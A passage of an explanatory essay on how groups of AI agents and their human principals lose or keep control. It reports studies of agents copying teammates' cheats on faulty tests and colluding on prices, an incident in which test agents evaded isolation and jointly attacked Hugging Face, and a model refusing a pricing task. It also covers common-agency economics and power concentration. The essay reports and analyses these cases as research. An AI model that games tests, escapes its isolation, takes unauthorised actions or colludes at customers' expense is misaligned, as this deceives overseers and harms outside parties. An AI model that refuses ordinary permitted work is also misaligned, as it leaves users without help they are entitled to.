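No agent had to disobey or pursue its own goal for these groups to fail. The agents could have pooled everything they knew, but they tended to settle on the answer the shared facts suggested. Their principal would have got a better answer by giving all the facts to one agent.

### Copying a teammate's cheat

Agents can also learn bad habits from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied *reward hacking*, or exploiting a flaw in the grading to get a passing score. Vaid gave each agent a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The agents were instructed not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to report a task they couldn't complete. The 17 experiments included 20,111 agents.

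When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% of them cheated. In teams, they could see what their teammates had submitted and whether an automatic check had accepted it. If a teammate's cheat had passed, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Catching cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but of the 172 agents who then saw them, 59 also cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission. Agents also learn a working method from seeing a cheat, which might explain why some copied cheats the reviewer had rejected.

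Cheating didn't always carry over to new problems. Within one conversation, 70% of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In another experiment, cheating spread through networks of 256 agents on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second.

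These agents mostly obeyed when alone, but it took little to change that. When Vaid told lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing anyone else's work. Each agent also submitted its own program, so if every agent had followed the rule whatever it saw, the team would have too. The experiments therefore show that an agent's behaviour when alone can be a poor guide to whether it will obey among others, not that reliable obedience fails to carry over to a team.

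In this harder test, Claude Opus 5.5 could see an accepted cheat in 84 cases, and every time it reported the faulty test instead of copying the cheat. Other Claude models may not do the same, since Vaid cites another study in which Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### Following the majority

Agents may follow one another even when they have nothing to gain. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) repeatedly showed one agent from a group all the others' opinions and asked which of two opinions it supported. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, on topics from immigration policy to cats versus dogs.

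Let m be the share of agents who support opinion A minus the share who support B. The chance that the next agent chooses A is approximately

> P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1},

where β is the strength of conformity, h is the agents' own leaning towards A, and tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. If the group is evenly split, the next agent chooses A 60% of the time. If 95% of the group supports B, it chooses A only 4% of the time, so a large group can stay on B's side for a very long time despite leaning towards A. If h is 0.4 instead, the group always drifts back to A. The dividing line for this value of β is about 0.27.

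With Gemma 3 27B, a group can get stuck on more than 60% of the opinion pairs, compared with about 30% for GPT-5-mini. Other groups corrected themselves. For example, Gemma agents that started with a large majority for fossil fuels always returned to renewable energy.

The agents in these simulations had no principal, task or memory. The results suggest how a mistaken majority could persist in a team, but an agent with clear orders and evidence to check might be much harder to sway.

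### When teammates help

Teams that behave better than a single agent are harder to find, but teammates can prevent some failures. Vaid showed each agent the work of six teammates. When one of the six had cheated, 61 of 80 agents cheated too. That fell to 12 of 80 when an honest teammate warned them about the faulty test and the rule, and to 2 of 80, or 2.5%, with two warnings. The last figure is lower than the 7% for agents working alone, although the two experiments used different sets of problems. In another experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if nobody had yet accepted or rejected the cheat, compared with 82% if it had already been accepted.

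Teams can also get more done. Anthropic asked 45 agents with a shared forum to look for security flaws in 15 software projects, and Mythos Preview agents found 266. The same model had found 21 when separate agents searched assigned parts of the code, but the team used about four times as much computation and could search more widely. In the parts of the code that both searched, the team and the separate agents found about the same number of flaws per unit of computation. The team did what Anthropic wanted, but this kind of work is nearly separable.

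### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Nobody had told them to do it, so this could look like a case of well-behaved agents going wrong as a group.

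The order of events makes this doubtful, because the premise that the agents were obedient had failed before they formed a group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that many agents were already looking for ways to cheat before they discovered one another. Most of these had received impossible tasks by mistake. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Attempts to cheat had also become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and the tests used weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products.

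Anderson argues that safety often doesn't carry over from individual agents to groups, and cites a separate result that agents that each accept correction may not accept it as a group. But he concedes that the agents in this incident were probably misbehaving already, and that the group may have influenced them more easily because it helped to justify what they were doing.

The incident is better evidence that a group can make existing misbehaviour worse. At the height of the attack, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board quickly joined in, even though they recognised it was outside their task. Some ran experiments to help the others, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own results. One agent hesitated to harm another company's systems, but a second agent told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

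It is hard to say how much the group contributed to this. The agents that found the message board were mostly those already inclined to cheat, so comparing them with the agents that never found it would exaggerate the board's influence. A fairer test would take agents that had each faced an impossible task alone and reported it, then let them talk to one another.

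## One AI model serving many principals

Anna's repair agents all worked for her, but a popular AI model works for millions of people at once, some of whom want conflicting things. Economists call it *common agency* when several principals share one agent. Manufacturers that sell through the same broker have a common agent, and so do state and federal governments that both use taxes to influence the same firm.

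Sharing a model wouldn't reduce anyone's control if it served each user as faithfully as a separate agent would. But someone has to decide which users' wishes come first when they conflict, and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes for every user.

### Bidding for a shared agent

*Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) models the case where principals can see what the agent does and know what each option is worth to everyone. Each principal offers the agent a menu of payments, one for each option. The agent picks the option with the highest total payment, and each principal pays what they offered for it.

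Suppose two principals share an agent who doesn't care which of three options it chooses.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Value to principal 1** | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| **Value to principal 2** | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| **Joint value** | 8 | 11 | 8 |
| **Principal 1's offer** | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| **Principal 2's offer** | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| **Total offer** | 5 | 5 | 5 |

These offers are *truthful*, meaning that a principal's offers for any two options differ by as much as the options differ in value to that principal, except that no offer can be less than zero. For example, principal 1 values A at 3 more than B and offers 3 more for it. All three options pay the agent 5, and it chooses B. If it chose A instead, principal 2 could raise her offer for B by a cent and gain almost 3.

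With B, principal 1 gets 5 and pays 2, and principal 2 gets 6 and pays 3, so each nets 3. With two principals and an indifferent agent, a principal's net gain is the highest joint value minus the most the other principal could get from any option, here 11 − 8 = 3. The agent keeps the rest, 8 + 8 − 11 = 5.

The principals end up with the best joint option without agreeing on it, but they lose nearly half its value to the agent because they disagree. If principal 1 valued A at only 6, the agent would keep 3 instead of 5, principal 1 would still net 3, and principal 2 would net 5. Principal 1's higher valuation in the example therefore shifts 2 from principal 2 to the agent, with no gain for principal 1.

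Offers that aren't truthful can lead to a worse result. Suppose principal 1 offers 8 for A, principal 2 offers 8 for C, and neither offers anything for B. The agent takes A or C and keeps 8, and both principals net 0. Neither can fix this alone, because buying B would take an offer of at least 8, and B is worth only 5 to one of them and 6 to the other. Bernheim and Whinston still expect truthful offers, because each principal always has a truthful offer that does as well as any other offer. Truthful equilibria are also stable if the principals can talk beforehand, even if they can't make binding agreements. *Common Agency and Coordination*, by Dixit, Grossman and Helpman, extends the result to cases where payments don't simply move value from one party to another, but it too assumes that everyone has complete information.

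### When principals can't see what the agent does

*Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) studies principals who can't see what their shared agent does. They see only the results, which depend partly on luck, and offer payments for good ones. The principals get the agent to act as it does for the lowest total payment possible, but they often get it to do the wrong thing. In a typical case the agent works less than it would if the principals cooperated, because each of J principals counts only 1/J of the gain from extra effort but the full extra cost of encouraging it.

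This problem arises when even cooperating principals would do worse because they can't observe the agent's actions. It doesn't arise, for example, if the agent is indifferent to risk, in which case the principals can do as well separately as together.

Incentives weaken further when the agent divides its effort among several tasks. The economist Avinash Dixit made this argument in the 1990s, and Dixit (1997), in *Power of Incentives in Private versus Public Organizations*, applied it to public bodies, which often answer to many principals. The Princeton-style model in a set of lecture notes, *Incentives for Effort* (2009), shows how it works. Each principal cares about one task, and a unit of success at it is worth p. Let c combine the agent's dislike of risk, the role of luck and the cost of effort. If the principals cooperate, they pay the agent a bonus per unit of

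> p/(1 + c).

If n principals act separately, their bonuses add up to only

> p/(1 + nc).

With p = €1 and c = 1, cooperating principals would pay a bonus of 50 cents. Separate principals would pay a total of 33 cents if there are two of them, 9 cents if there are ten, and a tenth of a cent if there are a thousand.

The bonus shrinks because the principals work against each other. With two principals, each offers 67 cents for success at her own task but fines the agent 33 cents for success at the other's. The fine makes the agent work less on the other task, so each principal can attract it with a smaller fixed salary. If neither principal could see the other's results, or if a rule stopped them from basing payments on those results, the bonus would return to 50 cents.

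An agent with private information causes similar trouble. Martimort, Semenov and Stole (2018) give the example of several government agencies that regulate one polluting utility. The utility can profit from knowing things that the agencies don't, and each agency tries to recover that profit for itself. When n agencies act separately, they put n times as much weight on recovering it as they would if they cooperated, which distorts the utility's decisions more. Principals can have trouble even when they agree. Lefebvre and Martimort (2023), in *Reform for Sale*, found that lobby groups with the same aim leave each other to pay for it when they can't see how hard a policymaker works.

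These losses aren't inevitable. *Incentives in Common Agency* proposes monitoring the agent only under certain conditions. If the agent minds risk much less as it gets richer, this can lead the principals to coordinate their incentives and can make the agent's tasks support each other rather than compete for its effort.

### Users give instructions, not bonuses

Most people who use an AI model don't reward it for good results. They tell it what to do and pay its developer, often the same amount however well the task goes. The money doesn't motivate the model. LaCroix (2026) also notes, in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, that human agents come with their own values, whereas people program an AI system's objectives. So there is no reason to think that a model with a thousand users will try a thousandth as hard for each of them.

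A human broker also has limited time, while a developer with enough computers can run a copy of the model for every user. One copy can argue for a new road while another argues against it. The users still disagree about the road, but they don't compete for the model's time.

Common agency fits the developer better. The developer makes many choices once for all its users, such as what to train the model on and what the model should refuse to do, and it does have money at stake. Bernheim and Whinston show that principals have more influence if they can reward the agent cheaply. In the example with options A, B and C, suppose the agent valued one euro from principal 1 more than two from principal 2. The agent would then choose A, which is worth nothing to principal 2. A developer might similarly design its model around a few large business customers, and individual users would have little to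 offer in return for a different design.

Users may also leave the work of improving the model to each other, because someone who spends an afternoon documenting a fault does all of that work but shares the benefit with everyone who uses the model. This is my reading of how the theory would apply, and the economists did not test it.

One of the remedies in *Common Agency* is an intermediary somewhat like an AI developer. The principals make their offers to the intermediary, who alone pays the agent, and this restores the result they would have reached by cooperating. The remedy works only if the principals can't go around the intermediary. Users of a commercial model are similarly limited, because they can't retrain it themselves. But the intermediary in the theory cares only about money, whereas AI developers have many views about what the agent should do.

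### Whose instructions prevail

A developer is therefore one of the model's principals and also decides how the model ranks them. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish their rules for this ranking.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, from January 2026, recognises three kinds of principal: Anthropic, *operators* (mainly businesses that build products with Claude) and users. Claude should generally trust them in that order, but the order isn't strict. Operators may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn it against users' basic interests. For example, Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere. Claude should also refuse if Anthropic asks for something seriously unethical, but it shouldn't undermine legitimate efforts to correct or stop it.

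The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec describes a chain of command. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Next come OpenAI's system-level rules, then instructions from businesses and programmers who build on the model, then instructions from users, and finally default guidelines, which users and businesses can change. If two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher level, or the later one if both come from the same level. Text that the model finds on a website has no authority by default.

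OpenAI's rules read more like a ranking of commands, while Anthropic's leave more to the model's judgement. But both companies put themselves first and normally put a business that builds on the model ahead of the people who use its product. Suppose Ben asks a seed company's assistant which wheat to plant, and the company has told it to recommend only its own seeds. Under either set of rules, the assistant could follow that instruction, even though Ben wants the best wheat from any seller. He controls the assistant only within the limits that the seed company and the AI developer set.

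This arrangement isn't necessarily bad for Ben. He can ask another assistant, and some of the limits protect him or protect other people from him. LaCroix argues that it makes little sense to call a system aligned without saying for whom, since a system can work perfectly for one group at the expense of another. Similarly, when a model has several principals and obeys the one with the higher rank, saying that "every AI obeys some human" leaves out which human it obeys.

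Neither ranking settles disagreements between equals well. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla share one conversation with an agent that controls all their pumps. Anna and Carla tell it to pump lightly, and then Ben tells it to pump heavily. If the agent treats all three as one user and follows the latest instruction, Ben gets his way against a majority, but he would have lost if he had spoken first. The agent could count votes instead, but then someone would have to choose the voting rule and deal with possible Condorcet cycles.

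When users talk to separate copies of a model, the copies may never detect conflicts between the users' orders. If the copies do interact, as in a negotiation, Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing its interests. Each copy then acts for its own principal. The agent in the menu auction chose the option with the highest joint value, but a shared model won't necessarily look for it.

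### Losing a second opinion

Anthropic's constitution also warns that copies of a model make highly correlated choices, so consistent mistakes add up. Sharing a model can therefore cause harm even if its users never disagree about whom it should obey.

In 2021, the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that firms can become worse off by adopting the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces. A simplified example shows why. Two firms each want to hire one of the same three applicants, one outstanding and two equally ordinary. A coin toss decides which firm chooses first.

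Each firm has its own reviewers, who rank the outstanding applicant first 60% of the time, second 20% of the time and last 20% of the time. The two firms' reviewers make their mistakes independently. The firms could instead use a shared algorithm that ranks her first 70% of the time, second 15% and last 15%.

If both firms rely on their own reviewers, the first firm hires her 60% of the time. When it doesn't, the second firm hires her 70% of the time. Its reviewers rank her first 60% of the time, and another 10% of the time they rank her second, behind the person the first firm has already hired. The chance that one of the firms hires her is therefore 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7, or 88%.

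If both firms use the algorithm, the first firm hires her 70% of the time. The second firm works from the same list, so it hires her only if she was second on it, which happens another 15% of the time. Her total chance of being hired is 85%. The table shows each firm's chance of hiring her, with firm 1's first.

| | Firm 2 uses its own reviewers | Firm 2 uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 uses its own reviewers** | 44% / 44% | 40.5% / 50.5% |
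| **Firm 1 uses the algorithm** | 50.5% / 40.5% | 42.5% / 42.5% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it. Both then end up with a lower chance than they started with, because each gets a better ranking than before but loses the benefit of a second opinion. This is a prisoner's dilemma, but it arises without either firm polluting or overcharging anyone.

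Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that such cases exist under fairly general assumptions about how reviewers and algorithms make mistakes. They compared the effect to Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows everyone down. But the loss occurs only when the algorithm is just somewhat better than the reviewers. In this example, the loss disappears once the algorithm ranks the outstanding applicant first or second more than 88% of the time. A sufficiently accurate shared model would be better for both firms than independent reviewers.

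### How alike the models' mistakes are

Firms may lose their second opinion even if they buy models from different developers. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two people guessing at random on a question with four options would agree only a third of the time when both were wrong. Models from the same developer tended to make more similar mistakes, but larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different developers.

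*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models improved. Models that graded other models' answers gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. Using one company's model to check another's may therefore catch fewer mistakes than people expect.

Some of this similarity could be less worrying than it looks. If a test's answer key is wrong, two good models will both be marked wrong for giving the right answer. Better models also make fewer mistakes, and their remaining mistakes may be on unusually misleading questions. Still, it is risky to assume that different models err independently.

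Even a moderate correlation matters when many people rely on AI. Suppose n people each use a model to estimate next year's wheat price. If a typical error is σ and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of their average estimate is

> σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

With 1,000 people and no correlation, the average is off by about 3% of σ. With a correlation of 0.3, it is off by 55% of σ, and increasing the number of people to a million would not reduce that error.

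Opinions can also become more alike, as they did on Habermolt when agents worked from their notes instead of interviewing their users. Having agents ask their principals more questions may be an easy remedy, since they would then have more to draw on than the tendencies that all copies of the model share.

### When it helps that everyone has the same agent

Similar choices are useful when people need to match each other. Two copies of a model would probably choose the same file format without discussing it, and the two generals who couldn't communicate might both have attacked at dawn if they had asked the same adviser. Copies can lose this advantage if they learn different rules, like the two that failed to clear a path for emergency vehicles. Similar choices are harmful when people need to spread out, as drivers do when one road is crowded.

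A shared model could also help people make agreements. Anna and Ben might each tell their agent to pump lightly as long as the other farm's agent has the same instruction. If both farms use the same model and the agents can check each other's orders, neither farmer has to worry about being the only one pumping lightly. The outcome would then follow a joint intention, and the farmers could change it together by agreeing on something else.

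Sometimes a common agent coordinates its principals without any agreement among them. Bernheim and Whinston describe rival manufacturers that hire the same marketing agent and each pay it a commission on sales. The agent chooses the marketing that maximises their combined profit, even though each firm sets its commission independently. This benefits the manufacturers, but their customers might prefer them to compete, and the same mechanism could make price collusion easier.

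Whether Anna and Ben have collective control is less clear if the developer does the coordinating. Suppose it trains its model to pump lightly wherever farms share an aquifer. Anna and Ben would each earn 3 instead of 1, but they would owe this to the developer's decision, much as subjects owe their good fortune to a kind ruler. The model might keep pumping lightly even if they both wanted to drain the aquifer.

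Some people would still count this as a gain in collective control, because nobody controlled how the aquifer was used before, and now a single set of rules does, which people could argue about and change. Updating one model is also easier than persuading a million farmers. I find this convincing only if the people affected have some power over the developer. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI model, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result. That gave the public some influence, but Anthropic still decided whom to ask and what to do with the answers.

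## People whom no agent represents

Agents also affect people who have no agent. Even if all the principals together get exactly what they want, these other people may have no control over what happens to them.

Suppose Anna's and Ben's agents agree to build a shared channel that drains salty water from both farms into a stream. Neither farmer could afford it alone. The salt kills the fish in a downstream pond owned by Dora, who has no agent. The table shows each person's gain or loss in thousands of euros.

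| | Anna | Ben | Dora | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No channel** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Channel** | 3 | 3 | −10 | −4 |

Anna and Ben have collective control over the channel because they can force either result and they get the one they jointly intend. Their agents have also cooperated perfectly by Sourbut and colleagues' measures, which count only the players. Dora can't force either result, so the claim that humans control the outcome is true of the two farmers but not of the three people the outcome affects.

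An agent would help Dora only as far as the law gave her something to bargain with. If the farmers may drain their land as they like, her agent could pay each of them €4,000 not to build. All three would be better off than with the channel, but Dora would have paid €8,000 to prevent harm to herself. If she has a right to clean water, the farmers would have to offer her at least €10,000 for a channel worth €6,000 to them, so they wouldn't build it.

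### When better cooperation makes things worse

The farmers' agents might fail to trust each other or to agree on how to split the cost. If they complete the deal with probability p, each farmer can expect to gain 3p and Dora can expect to lose 10p. Making the agents better at cooperating therefore helps the farmers, but Dora loses more than they gain.

Cooperation doesn't always hurt outsiders. If Dora had a well that drew on the farms' aquifer, she would benefit when the farmers agreed to pump lightly. The effect depends on whether outsiders suffer or benefit when the principals compete. Customers usually benefit from competition because it lowers prices.

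### Sellers' agents that keep prices high

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether AI agents would keep prices high if nobody told them to. Two agents running on GPT-4 set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. The firms' products were similar and cost 1 to make. After each round, each agent saw both prices and its own firm's sales and profit. It could write notes for its next turn but couldn't communicate with the other agent.

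The instructions made the user's long-run profit the top priority and didn't mention collusion. In 21 runs, they also included a warning against anything that would undermine profitability. In another 21, they included a statement that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, defined as the Nash equilibrium of a single round. With the warning, profits came close to what a monopolist who owned both firms would earn.

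Fish and colleagues repeated that version with GPT-5.2 in February 2026. The table shows averages over the last 50 rounds.

| | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Competitive level** | 1.47 | 22.29 |
| **GPT-4, told that lower prices sell more** | 1.69 | 28.62 |
| **GPT-5.2, warned not to undermine profitability** | 1.79 | 27.19 |
| **Monopoly level** | 1.92 | 33.75 |

Moving from the competitive price to the monopoly price raises the firms' combined profit by about 23. The experiment's demand formula implies that customers lose about 39, because they pay more for what they buy and some stop buying. As with the channel, the people without a say lose more than the principals gain.

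The agents seem to have kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. Fish and colleagues returned to early rounds of the GPT-4 runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose again. Its price rose by 0.039 on average, about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered the price by almost the same amount. The agents also tended to cut their prices after a rival did, and the threat of such retaliation can keep a cartel's members from undercutting each other.

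Much the same happened when the agents were buying. In repeated auctions, agents reminded that lower bids mean lower payments often bid well below what the item was worth to them. Their profit averaged 11.5% of the item's value, at the auctioneer's expense, compared with 0.6% for agents reminded that higher bids win more often.

In its August 2026 study, Anthropic ran a pricing game with three to eight agents. Each paid the same wholesale prices and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents could message each other privately, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic published no figures on how far prices rose above cost, so the study is better evidence of how readily agents collude than of how much their collusion would cost customers.

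Whether AI agents keep prices high can depend on how they are set up. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a harsher market, in which the cheapest seller gets all the customers. Most ordinary pricing algorithms end up charging close to cost there, though some need millions of rounds. Language-model agents kept prices high against each other when they chose a new price every round and saw the full history of their rival's prices. Prices fell towards the competitive level when the agents saw only a summary of past results and updated their pricing plan every 25 or 50 rounds. When agents with different setups competed, one sometimes held its price high while the other learned to charge a little less, so both prices stayed above cost.

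### What protects the customers

In all these markets, the sellers' agents served their principals at the customers' expense. Competition law is supposed to protect customers, but it is easier to apply when people have agreed to fix prices. The economist Timo Klein, whom Fish and colleagues quote, warned in 2020 that firms might not know what strategy their algorithms had learned. A merchant could use an AI model in good faith, ask it whether it would collude, and receive a reassuring answer like the one GPT-4 gave in October 2024.

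Prosecutors may not accept ignorance as an excuse. In May 2026, Daniel Glad of the US Department of Justice said in a speech that "'The model did it' is not compliance." But it is hard to know what a regulator should inspect. Bichler and colleagues conclude that inspecting a firm's instructions and choice of model isn't enough, because prices also depend on what information the agent receives and how often it acts.

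Giving every customer a shopping agent wouldn't necessarily help either. An agent that compares prices can't find a bargain if all the sellers have matched their prices. With agents, the customers would be principals too, but they would have no more say over the price than before.

### Other people without an agent

Some people will have no capable agent because they can't afford one. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, more than 800 million people live on less than $3 a day. A government could provide them with public agents, as some courts provide lawyers, or pass laws that protect them whether or not they have an agent. But a public agent might be less capable than the agents it deals with, and a law usually helps only after someone has noticed the harm and proved who caused it.

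People in other countries may have good agents and still have no say in decisions that affect them. A government can negotiate for its people, but only if it has some leverage and cares what they want. 80,000 Hours estimates that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. Leverage may also be scarce. Governing Transformative AI's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

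*The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes a commitment that President Trump and the heads of large AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. The "morally binding" commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and no public authority will receive reports or impose penalties. Görgen describes the governments of the Global South as onlookers, although their citizens use the same models.

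Parents, guardians and trustees could instruct agents for children. A good trustee does what is best for a child, which isn't always what the child wants, so this protects her welfare without giving her control. That is obviously right for a toddler but more troubling for a sixteen-year-old whose parents are spending her inheritance. However, a court can replace a bad trustee, and the sixteen-year-old will soon be old enough to complain for herself.

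Future people can't complain to anyone who is making decisions now. We could appoint an official or an AI agent to speak for the people of 2100, but someone alive today would have to write the instructions, and nobody from 2100 could correct them. Constitutional rules may not restrain the present generation if they are easy to repeal, and if they are almost impossible to repeal, they also bind the people they were meant to protect, who may want something else.

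Developers could protect all these groups at once by building rules into their models. A model might refuse to arrange a deal that leaves someone outside it much worse off. The model would then be doing more than obeying its user, and outsiders would depend on the developer to write good rules and keep them in place. The rules also have to affect what the model does. GPT-4's reassurance about collusion didn't stop it from pricing above the competitive level.

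Principals may also avoid models that protect outsiders. Fish and colleagues tested several models as the only seller in a market before choosing one for their main experiment. In two of three runs, Anthropic's Claude 2.1 refused to continue, in one case because its advice might take advantage of consumers. They chose GPT-4 because it found the most profitable price every time. A shopkeeper would probably have done the same. Claude 2.1 may have been overcautious, since setting a price is normally harmless, but a more sensible refusal would also cost the shopkeeper money.

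### Who should have a say

Many political theorists think Dora should have a say about the channel. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, state the *all-affected principle* this way: people affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, gives a reason that fits Dora's case well: people without a say are likely to be subject to forces they can barely control.

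The principle is hard to apply because whether the channel affects Dora depends on whether the farmers build it, and that may depend on whether she has a vote. If she has a veto and uses it, the channel never affects her, so it seems she had no claim to a veto. The political philosopher Goodin avoids this circle in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* by including everyone whom any possible decision might affect. Since a group could decide almost anything, that means giving nearly everyone in the world a say in nearly everything.

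*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that this is the only coherent reading but argues that it defeats the principle's purpose. The principle was meant to determine where to draw the boundaries of a democratic group, and it can't do that if they always include everyone. The principle can also exclude people, because someone whom a decision doesn't affect would have no right to vote on it.

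A vote might not save Dora's pond anyway, because if she, Anna and Ben decide by majority, the channel wins two to one. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* points out that if the right to take part comes from having interests at stake, it isn't obvious why people with unequal stakes should have equal rights. *The All Affected Principle*, by Angell and Huseby, discusses giving people votes in proportion to how much a decision affects them. Dora would then have 10 votes against the farmers' 6, and the channel would lose. But someone would have to measure the stakes, and all three people have a reason to exaggerate theirs.

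Another proposal they discuss, by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca, gives everyone the same total voting power to divide among decisions as they like. Dora could save most of hers for the channel, but she would still lose if the farmers did the same.

Future people are a further difficulty because they can't vote at all. Tännsjö argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* that this is no objection, because we can't affect people who will live several generations from now. A familiar argument for similar conclusions is that today's choices change who is born, so nobody in the distant future could say that a different choice would have left them better off. Even if that is right, the people of 2100 would have no control over how much water their ancestors left them.

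*Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* defends a more modest version of the principle. It bases people's entitlement to be included on their essential interests in self-development and self-determination, and leaves open which institutions should include them. This version seems the most useful for AI agents because it explains what is wrong with ignoring Dora without requiring a worldwide vote on every drainage channel. But it doesn't give the farmers a reason to include her, and each would lose €3,000 if she could stop them. Goodin's *Proximity Principle, Adieu* describes a similar case in Britain, where many middle-class people who gained the vote in 1832 then resisted extending it to others because more voters would have diluted their own power.

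### When AI obeys very few people

In the extreme case, nearly everyone is in Dora's position. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (November 2026) estimated about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people, or fewer than one in every 330 million alive today, will end up controlling humanity's future.

The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. The overall chance of such an outcome also depends on how likely those assumptions are. nonplus gives wide ranges and says the numbers mix gut estimates with a simple model, which relies on more detailed gut estimates. The model can't make those guesses much more reliable, though it may make them more consistent.

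The reasoning about how it might happen is more informative than the total. Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic leader allying with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8%, mainly because the company's own government could see the danger and has the means to stop it.

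Obedient AI could make such a takeover easier. *Extreme power concentration*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that rulers have always needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers who could refuse orders and officials who could carry them out slowly. AI agents might be far more loyal. If rulers also stopped needing human workers, people would lose the leverage that Kulveit and colleagues say has kept institutions serving them.

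Having so few principals would make many of the other problems easier. Twenty-five people can meet in one room, form a joint intention and have their agents carry it out. They could have nearly perfect collective control over the future while eight billion others had none. They might rule well, but they would probably bring fewer moral views to their decisions. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* raises this concern about concentrated power in general.

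*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) proposes ways to stop a small group from using AI to seize power. These include rules about what people may legitimately use AI for, technical measures to enforce those rules, and making sure that several parties can prevent a coup. For such rules to work, an AI system would sometimes have to refuse an order from the person it normally obeys.

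## Whether principals can notice and stop collective processes in time

Even if everyone has an agent and a say, people may find out too late that their agents are collectively doing something nobody wants. To control an outcome, people must be able to change it if they change their minds partway through. They may be unable to because the process moves faster than they can respond, or because their agents have a reason not to wait for them.

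### How much delay people can afford

Let x be how far something has drifted from where people want it, such as a price or the water level in an aquifer. Left alone, the drift grows at a rate r. People push back in proportion to a reading of x, but by the time their response takes effect, the reading is d old. The drift then changes at a rate of

> r × x(now) − k × x(d ago),

where k is the strength of the response. If k is smaller than r, the response is too weak to stop the growth. If k is too large, people keep pushing after the drift has gone, like someone in a hotel shower who turns the tap too far because the water takes a while to warm up. Each swing is then bigger than the last. A strength that avoids both problems exists only if

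> r × d < 1.

This puts the longest workable delay at about 1.44 times the time the drift takes to double.

| Doubling time | Longest workable delay |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 87 minutes |
| 1 week | 10 days |
| 5 years | 7 years |

The delay includes the time people need to notice the problem, find its cause, agree on a response and carry it out. A committee that meets monthly can't steer a process that doubles weekly, and boards that drop their check-ins lengthen their own delay. The delay also needs to be well below the limit. If it is half the limit, any k between 1 and 2.5 times r will work. At 90% of the limit, k has to be between 1 and 1.17 times r, which is hard to achieve without knowing r almost exactly.

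An accurate forecast removes the limit. If people know how fast the drift grows and remember what they have already done about it, they can calculate the present drift from an old reading, as station 1 could with the pole. But small errors in the forecast grow quickly. If a process doubles every 60 minutes and someone thinks it doubles every 66, after ten hours they will expect about half the true amount. A new disturbance also grows unopposed until people respond. With a doubling time of an hour and a delay of a day, it grows nearly 17 million-fold.

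An automatic brake shortens the delay instead. It doesn't need a forecast, but people have to decide in advance what should trigger it. A complete shutdown works after any delay, as long as people can still carry it out, but it doesn't undo the damage already done.

### The flash crash

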